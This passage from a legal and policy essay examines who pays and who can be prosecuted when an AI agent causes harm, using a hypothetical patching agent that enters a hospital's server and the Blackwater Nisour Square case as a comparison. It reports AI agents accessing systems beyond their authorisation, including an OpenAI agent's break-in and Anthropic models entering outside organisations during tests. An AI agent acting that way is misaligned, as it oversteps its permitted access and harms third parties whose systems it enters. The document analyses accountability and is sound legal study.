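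A third possibility is to make the prime contractor liable for everything, through a statute or a promise in its contract with the agency that the hospital can enforce. The hospital then has one company to sue. The prime contractor pays $10 million and tries to recover each supplier's share, but ends up $4 million short because of the operator.

| Rule (amounts in millions of dollars) | Operator | Integrator | Developer | Prime contractor | Hospital receives |
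|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| All three liable for the whole | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Prime contractor liable, no caps | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Prime contractor liable, integrator's liability capped | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

### Caps and indemnities

The last row of the table is the most realistic, because suppliers rarely accept unlimited liability. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) explains that integration contracts often cap liability based on the fees, with higher "super caps" for certain kinds of claim. An integrator's fees may be small compared with the damage an agent can do, and neither side can estimate the risk well. The firm expects that arguments over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal until standard terms emerge.

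Suppose the integrator charged $1.5 million and its contract limits its liability to that amount. The prime contractor can then recover only half of the integrator's $3 million share. The cap does not bind the hospital, which never agreed to it. If the hospital sues the integrator directly, the integrator owes whatever the court orders, and can recover the amount above $1.5 million from the prime contractor only if the prime contractor promised to cover it.

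The table also assumes that the prime contractor can recover $2 million from the developer. The contractor has no contract with the developer, so the cap in the developer's standard terms probably doesn't apply between them. But it would ordinarily have to prove that the developer was liable to the hospital. If it couldn't, it would have to recover the developer's share through the integrator, whose $1.5 million has already been used up, and the contractor's loss would rise to $7.5 million.

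An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, but other contract terms can limit it. Integration contracts often exclude indirect losses, and the integrator might argue that money the prime contractor paid to a hospital is an indirect loss. So the indemnity should expressly cover claims by outsiders, and the contract should state whether the liability cap applies to them. Mayer Brown warns that traditional indemnities focus on intellectual property and may not cover an agent's actions, and that AI providers' indemnities are typically narrow and subject to many conditions.

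The firm generally holds that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. If the prime contractor insisted on a particular model against the integrator's advice, it should pay more when that model fails. If the integrator chose the model and the account, it should be responsible for both. This is sensible, though the firm concedes that many failures have causes that nobody in the chain fully controls.

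### Insurance and its exclusions

If the operator had carried $5 million of insurance that covered the accident, it could have paid its full share. The hospital would have recovered its whole loss under every rule in the table, and neither the integrator nor the developer would have paid for the operator's mistakes.

Government contracts have often required too little insurance against harm to outsiders. For cost-reimbursement contracts, the federal purchasing rules have long set a minimum of $500,000 per accident for bodily injury, and have required cover for property damage only in special circumstances. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Defense Base Act made contractors insure their own workers against injury and death. If a subcontractor had no such insurance, the company above it became responsible for the compensation. This protected guards and truck drivers reasonably well, but the Act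 did nothing for Iraqis whom the guards shot. The same design would work for AI agents if it covered outsiders. Every company that can affect the agent would carry a set amount of insurance, and the prime contractor would pay if any of them had no policy.

Such cover may be hard to find. In 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to approve exclusions for AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, has offered insurers an optional exclusion for injury or damage arising from generative AI. An operator could show the prime contractor a valid certificate for $5 million of general liability insurance that would pay nothing if an agent caused the loss. The contract should require the operator to provide the full policy, including its exclusions, and to notify the prime contractor if the insurer changes them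 at renewal.

A few insurers do cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018, and the start-ups Armilla and AIUC began selling cover for AI failures in 2025. These insurers want to test a system before they cover it, which could give the prime contractor a useful outside opinion of the agent. But they have little claims history on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers are used to spreading the cost of unrelated accidents, so the risk of simultaneous claims may keep coverage limits low.

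The hospital may have its own insurance against computer failures. Its insurer would pay first and then take over the claim against the companies, so the court case could be between two insurers. Reed Smith advises companies facing the new European rules to check how their product, cyber and technology policies fit together. A loss caused by an agent could be left uncovered by all three policies.

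### Is strict liability unfair to developers?

Strict liability means a company pays for certain harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes applying it to the most dangerous AI development, partly because ordinary negligence law gives developers too little reason to reduce risks that only they understand. A hospital can rarely show which additional test a developer should have run, and under strict liability it would not need to.

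The main objection, which Reed and colleagues share, is that developers don't see how customers use their models. Microsoft, which develops and sells AI, funded their research, but the point is good. The developer in the hospital example did not know about the account with too much access, and its privacy promises may have prevented it from looking. A developer that expects to pay for such mistakes might refuse small customers or demand to monitor everyone's work. A developer that publishes its model for download can't refuse customers or monitor their work.

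The objection is weaker against liability for defects in the model itself. A developer doesn't need to know about the hospital to test whether its model stays within its instructions. It can also see patterns across customers and spread the cost through its prices. The European directive divides liability in roughly the right way. A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions that product's manufacturer gave. Under that rule, the developer would pay if its model ignored clear limits, but not for the integrator's choice of account.

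Joint liability produces the harsher result in the hospital example. The developer's share of the loss was $2 million, but it pays $3.6 million because the operator had no money. The prime contractor chose the operator, without the developer or the integrator, and could have checked its accounts and insurance before signing. Making the prime contractor cover the $4 million the operator can't pay puts that cost on the company best able to avoid it, and the hospital is still paid in full.

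This would make small companies less willing to act as prime contractors, and those that did would charge more. The agency would then pay for the risk through the contract price, instead of leaving it with a hospital that had no part in the deal. If the prime contractor might also run out of money, the agency should ask for proof of insurance before the agent starts running.

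## Prosecuting across borders

Damages and insurance can repay the hospital, but they don't punish anyone. If a manager at the operator saw the alarms and let the agent carry on to avoid delaying a payment, the hospital's patients might reasonably want that manager prosecuted. Police with a warrant can also seize records that a victim's lawyers might spend years requesting. But the main attempt to prosecute security contractors in Iraq took seven years to reach a verdict, and a president later pardoned the four men the jury had convicted.

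### Nisour Square and Coalition Order 17

On September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded near a compound in Baghdad where American officials were meeting. Nineteen Blackwater guards drove to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, to keep an exit route open for the officials. When a white Kia kept moving towards their convoy, guards shot the driver and then fired on the cars and people around it. Seventeen Iraqis died. The guards said they had come under attack, and radio logs recorded them reporting gunfire. FBI investigators concluded that the guards had killed at least 14 of the 17 without cause.

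Iraq could not put the guards on trial. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the US-led occupation government, had revised its Order 17 on June 27, 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. The order gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi legal process for anything they did under the terms of a contract or subcontract. If a contractor's own government certified that the contractor had acted under the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept that as conclusive, so a judge could not then rule that shooting motorists fell outside the contract. The United States could have waived the immunity but did not. The immunity ended too late for this case, in January 2009, when a new agreement between the two countries took effect.

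### What the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act covers

American murder law mostly stops at the border, so federal prosecutors needed a statute that applied in Baghdad. They used the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which Congress passed in 2000. Its main provisions are:

- The conduct must have taken place outside the United States, and must be an offence that would carry more than a year in prison on federal territory such as a military base.
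- The suspect must have been employed by the armed forces abroad, accompanying them as a dependant, or serving in them. The Act mostly leaves serving soldiers to courts martial.
- People "employed by" the forces include the Defense Department's contractors, its subcontractors at any tier, and their employees.
- Since October 2004, they have also included other agencies' contractors, but only to the extent that their work supports the Defense Department's mission overseas.
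- The Act does not count citizens or ordinary residents of the host country as employed by or accompanying the forces.
- If a foreign government with recognised jurisdiction has prosecuted the same conduct or is doing so, an American prosecution needs approval from the Attorney General or the deputy.
- Military police may arrest suspects abroad and hand them to American civilian officers or, in some cases, to the host country.

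Congress extended the Act to other agencies after Abu Ghraib, where the interrogators' contract had come through the Interior Department. The Blackwater guards worked for the State Department, and their lawyers argued that protecting diplomats was that department's mission, not the military's. Prosecutors answered that soldiers would otherwise have had to do the job, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this in *United States v. Slatten* in August 2017, almost ten years after the killings. The reasoning would be hard to apply to an embassy guard in a country where the American military has no mission.

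On October 4, 2007, within three weeks of the shooting, the House of Representatives voted 389 to 30 to close that gap by covering every agency's contractors in war zones, but the Senate never voted. In 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative David Price proposed the Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which would have covered listed serious crimes committed anywhere abroad by employees and contractors of every agency outside the Defense Department. A Senate committee approved a version in 2011, although senators disagreed over how to treat intelligence work. Both sponsors left Congress in January 2023, and no version has become law.

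### The compelled statements

State Department investigators interviewed the guards within hours of the shooting, and two days later the guards signed written statements. The forms included a warning that they could lose their jobs if they refused, and a promise that nobody would use the statements, or anything learned from them, in a criminal case. American courts enforce such promises, so when the government gets statements by threatening people's jobs, prosecutors who later charge those people must show that their evidence did not come from the statements.

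Prosecutors charged five guards in December 2008, and a sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty to manslaughter. By then the press had published parts of the statements and witnesses had read them. On December 31, 2009, Judge Ricardo Urbina dismissed the case against all five. He found that the trial team had used the statements to build its case, despite repeated warnings from senior prosecutors whose job was to prevent that. The D.C. Circuit revived the case on April 22, 2011, holding that Urbina should have separated the tainted evidence from the rest, witness by witness and line by line.

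The delay also meant that the time limit for charging Nicholas Slatten with manslaughter had passed when prosecutors brought new charges against four of the men in October 2013. The D.C. Circuit enforced the limit, so prosecutors charged him with murder, which has no time limit.

### Trials, sentences and pardons

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2014 | A jury convicts Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence |
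| April 13, 2015 | Judge Royce Lamberth sentences Slatten to life and each of the others to 30 years and a day |
| August 4, 2017 | The D.C. Circuit orders a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the others |
| September 5, 2018 | The jury in Slatten's second trial cannot agree |
| December 19, 2018 | A third jury convicts Slatten of murder, and he again receives a life sentence in August 2019 |
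| September 5, 2019 | Lamberth gives Slough 15 years, Liberty 14 and Heard about twelve and a half |
| December 22, 2020 | President Trump pardons all four |

The appeals court gave Slatten a new trial because the jury in the joint trial never heard that a co-defendant had told investigators he fired the first shots himself. The 30-year sentences came from a law that sets a minimum sentence for using a machine gun in a violent crime. The court found that minimum cruel and unusual for men whose employer had issued them the weapons for their work.

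About thirty Iraqi witnesses travelled to Washington for the first Nisour Square trial, and two juries convicted Slatten of murder. But prosecutors charged only the men who fired, not Blackwater. In 2012 the company, by then renamed, agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle other charges, which mainly concerned arms exports.

United Nations experts said the pardons violated American obligations under international law. A president can pardon only federal crimes, so a conviction in a state court or in Iraq would have stood. There was no such conviction, because the killings happened abroad and Order 17 had kept the case out of Iraqi courts.

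### How the Montreux Document divides the duties

Seventeen governments, including those of the United States and Iraq, agreed the Montreux Document in September 2008, a year after the killings. More than fifty now support it. It is not a treaty. It restates existing law on private military and security companies in armed conflict, adds about seventy recommended practices, and sorts the duties by a state's connection to the company:

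- The contracting state hires the company, and may count as the contracting state for a subcontractor too. It keeps its own legal obligations when it hires someone else to do the work, and it may not hire out tasks that the law of war reserves for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.
- The territorial state is where the company works. It must do what it can to make the company respect the law of war, and the document recommends that it license companies and keep its courts able to try their staff.
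- The home state is where the company has its registration or, if its managers work elsewhere, its main office. The document recommends that it consider licensing the company's exports of services.

The contracting, territorial and home states must all search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. For lesser crimes, the document mostly recommends that states give their courts jurisdiction. It works best when all three governments are able and willing to act. At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting state and the home state, and it had written the order that stopped the territorial state from acting.

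The document's categories are a useful start for a civilian agency's patching agent, although the document does not apply to one. The categories would need to allow for a chain that can have five or six home states, one for each company, and for an agent that may run on a server in one country and do damage in another.

### When a contractor's act counts as the state's own

If a contractor's act counts as an act of the state that hired it, the injured country can demand that the state stop, apologise or pay. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual tests in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental authority, such as policing, that the law had given it, or if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice takes "control" to mean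 effective control of the particular operation, so paying a company and supervising it in general are not enough.

The two tests treat disobedience differently. A state is still responsible when a company with police powers exceeds the state's instructions while using those powers, but it is generally not responsible when a company without such powers ignores its instructions.

The United States would probably not be responsible for the intrusion itself, because patching software is not an exercise of governmental authority and the agency never told anyone to enter the hospital's server. The government could be responsible if a vetted company hacked foreign criminals under the August 2026 memorandum, even if the company's agent went too far, because the company would be helping with criminal investigations on the government's written direction. In the hospital case, the agency could also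 be at fault for its own conduct, for example if it learned that the agent was still in the hospital's network and did nothing. Governments disagree about how far international law obliges them to stop harmful cyber activity that they did not order.

### The hospital example in three countries

Suppose the American agency's operator is in Canada, the server it rents is in Germany, and the hospital is in the Netherlands.

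| Country | What is there | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The operator, its staff and its records | Search the office, question staff and prosecute | Proving that someone at least knowingly ran the risk |
| Germany | The rented server | Preserve and copy the server's contents for the others | Nobody there did anything, and computer sabotage requires intent |
| Netherlands | The hospital and its logs | Prosecute over harm on its own territory | The suspects and most of the evidence are abroad |
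| United States | The agency and the prime contractor | Prosecute if the hospital's server affects American commerce | Proving intentional access |

The Dutch would be the keenest to act, and their law punishes people who damage data or disable computers through carelessness. But the maximum sentence for some of these offences is only weeks or months, and countries usually extradite only for crimes punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Unless the failure had endangered patients' lives, which carries a heavier penalty, a Dutch court might have to try the Canadians in their absence.

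Canada is the best place to prosecute because the people involved are there. Its offence of computer mischief requires a "wilful" act, but the Criminal Code counts an act as wilful if the person knew it would probably cause the damage and went ahead recklessly. A technician who dismissed repeated alarms about the hospital's server might meet that test, but one who slept through them probably would not.

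All four countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which lets police in one country ask police in another to preserve data quickly, before a formal request for it arrives. The Dutch should use this on the first day, because a hosting company may wipe a rented server as soon as the customer stops paying. None of the four governments has exempted AI contractors from local law, the way Order 17 exempted guards, but each may expect another to take the case. An American pardon would not protect the operator's staff from a Canadian or Dutch conviction.

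### Crimes of intent without a person who intended them

Most hacking offences assume a person who knows whose computer they are entering. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The operator's shift manager believed the agent was patching three of the agency's servers. On that evidence, neither the shift manager nor anyone else in the chain has committed the crime.

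Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face break-in, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Yet *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that no criminal charges had followed by October 13. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands.

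Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. Kajunju thinks that only the first company whose agents broke into someone's systems could say it didn't know agents could do that, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". This stretches the word, because a car maker knows that some of its customers will kill pedestrians, but we wouldn't say that it knowingly kills them. Past incidents do establish that companies are aware of the risk, which is the usual starting point for recklessness.

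A civil case may test the question first. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law, seeking an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The same law makes hacking a crime, generally only when the person acted knowingly, so a ruling on what a company "knows" about its agents could also guide prosecutors.

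### Recklessness, supervision and corporate crime

A person is reckless if they see a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has a suitable provision, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. They think it could apply to a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards, has it look for weaknesses in software and leaves it with a link to the outside world, as OpenAI did before the break-in.

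But under that provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had written a self-spreading program that jammed computers across the country. Morris had not wanted to jam them, but he had written the program to get into machines he had no right to use. The case is good authority that a defendant cannot escape liability because a program ran without further orders. It doesn't help against the operator of a patching agent, because nobody built the agent to enter hospital computers.

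Even under a pure recklessness test, the outcome would differ between companies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed a configuration error that left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection. A company that leaves a connection open by mistake is careless, whereas one that decides to weaken a safeguard has at least thought about the danger. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every such decision. The record might clear the people who made it if their reasons were good, but otherwise it would prove that they knew of the danger.

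In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking. Such an order can redirect investigators, but prosecutors must still prove intent when the crime requires it.

Failure to supervise is a more natural charge, since it depends on what people did and not on the agent's intent. The Montreux Document notes that a security company's managers can be guilty of international crimes committed by staff under their effective control if they failed to control them. The Budapest Convention makes its members hold a company liable when a senior person's lack of supervision allowed an offence for the company's benefit. In Britain, large organisations have been criminally liable since September 2025 for failing to prevent fraud, unless they had reasonable prevention procedures. All these rules are limited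 when applied to agents because they require somebody else to have committed the underlying crime, and the Budapest Convention specifies "a natural person", which an agent is not.

Corporate criminal liability in the United States has a similar limitation. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the company. Some courts have let prosecutors add together what several employees knew. That would help against a single large company if one engineer knew that an account had too much access and another knew that nobody watched the alarms. In the hospital example, the first engineer worked for the integrator and the second for the operator, so neither company knew both facts.

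Canada has gone furthest towards solving this. For crimes of negligence, its Criminal Code lets a court convict an organisation based on the combined conduct of several "representatives", a term that includes contractors, if a senior officer also fell far below the proper standard of care. This rule doesn't cover computer mischief, which is not a crime of negligence. But if a patient died because the hospital lost its bookings, prosecutors could consider criminal negligence causing death, and the operator's conduct might count against the prime contractor.

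A legislature could get around the lack of a criminal by punishing the dangerous arrangement, such as running an agent that nobody can stop. Food law has precedents for this. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't done so. He was fined $250. Courts accept such offences partly because the penalties are small, and few people would want a manager imprisoned for years on the same basis.

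### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, the day after Ohm testified, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Developers who knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

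The standard for operators is harder to define. In Mills's version, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Almost all operators know they are running an agent, so this could cover any operator whose agent did something reckless. In 葉's version, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, and very few operators would know that. Both versions also call the agent reckless, although software has no awareness of risk in the legal sense. A court could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been reckless, but it would be better for Congress to write the test into law.

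Developers appear to face the stricter rule. Two days before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan as covering "reckless design". "Reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are the language of negligence, which rarely leads to prison. It also isn't clear where an integrator would fit. The company that built the patching agent on someone else's model is probably an "AI agent developer", and the company that trained the model may be one too. If so, both might have to answer for safeguards that each had expected the other to provide.

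The published accounts of the bill don't include fines or prison terms, though Murphy said executives could face jail. Under the existing Act, a first offence of recklessly causing damage through an intentional intrusion can bring up to five years in prison in the more serious cases, which include interference with a patient's medical treatment. The bill might apply those same penalties to operators and developers.

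Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws against hacking are supposed to apply to any technology. That is a good reason to avoid writing today's products into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving the problem alone, since the law treats a person and an agent differently in practice. At the hearing, Republican senators including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott worried more about falling behind China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that a government as controlling as China's was unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

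Ohm would go further than the sponsors on liability. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, and a right for victims to sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so they have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. A right to sue without proving intent would help the hospital more than a conviction would.

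Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to, and Hawley's own press release said only that they had announced it. No committee had publicly acted on it by early December.

### Is it worth prosecuting people for what an agent did?

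One view is that criminal law matters less for AI than it did for guards, because prison cannot deter an agent and convicting a technician does not fix the agent's other copies. On this view, the money for a seven-year prosecution would do more good if spent on testing.

People make the decisions that matter, and they fear prison. Someone chose to give the integrator's account too much access, and someone at the operator decided how many technicians to put on the night shift. Criminal penalties are also useful where civil ones fail. The operator in the hospital example had $1 million and owed $5 million, so a larger judgment would not have worried its owners, but the prospect of prison might have.

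The reply is right about people who knew of a danger and hid or ignored it, but it is much weaker for honest mistakes. A technician who fears prison will be slower to report a mistake, and early reports prevent more harm than later convictions. The best targets for prosecutors are therefore acts that require a human decision: deleting logs, lying to investigators, or restarting an AI agent after seeing it inside a stranger's network. Federal law already punishes the first two, and neither charge depends on what the agent intended.

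Nisour Square also suggests how to avoid spoiling such a case. If an agency orders an operator's staff to explain an accident or lose their jobs, prosecutors may be unable to use the answers. Deciding whether to compel answers from guards was hard, because their own accounts were often the only evidence. But most of the evidence about an agent is in logs that exist before anyone is questioned, and American companies have no right to withhold their records on the ground of self-incrimination. Investigators should copy the logs first, and ask a prosecutor before they compel anyone to talk.
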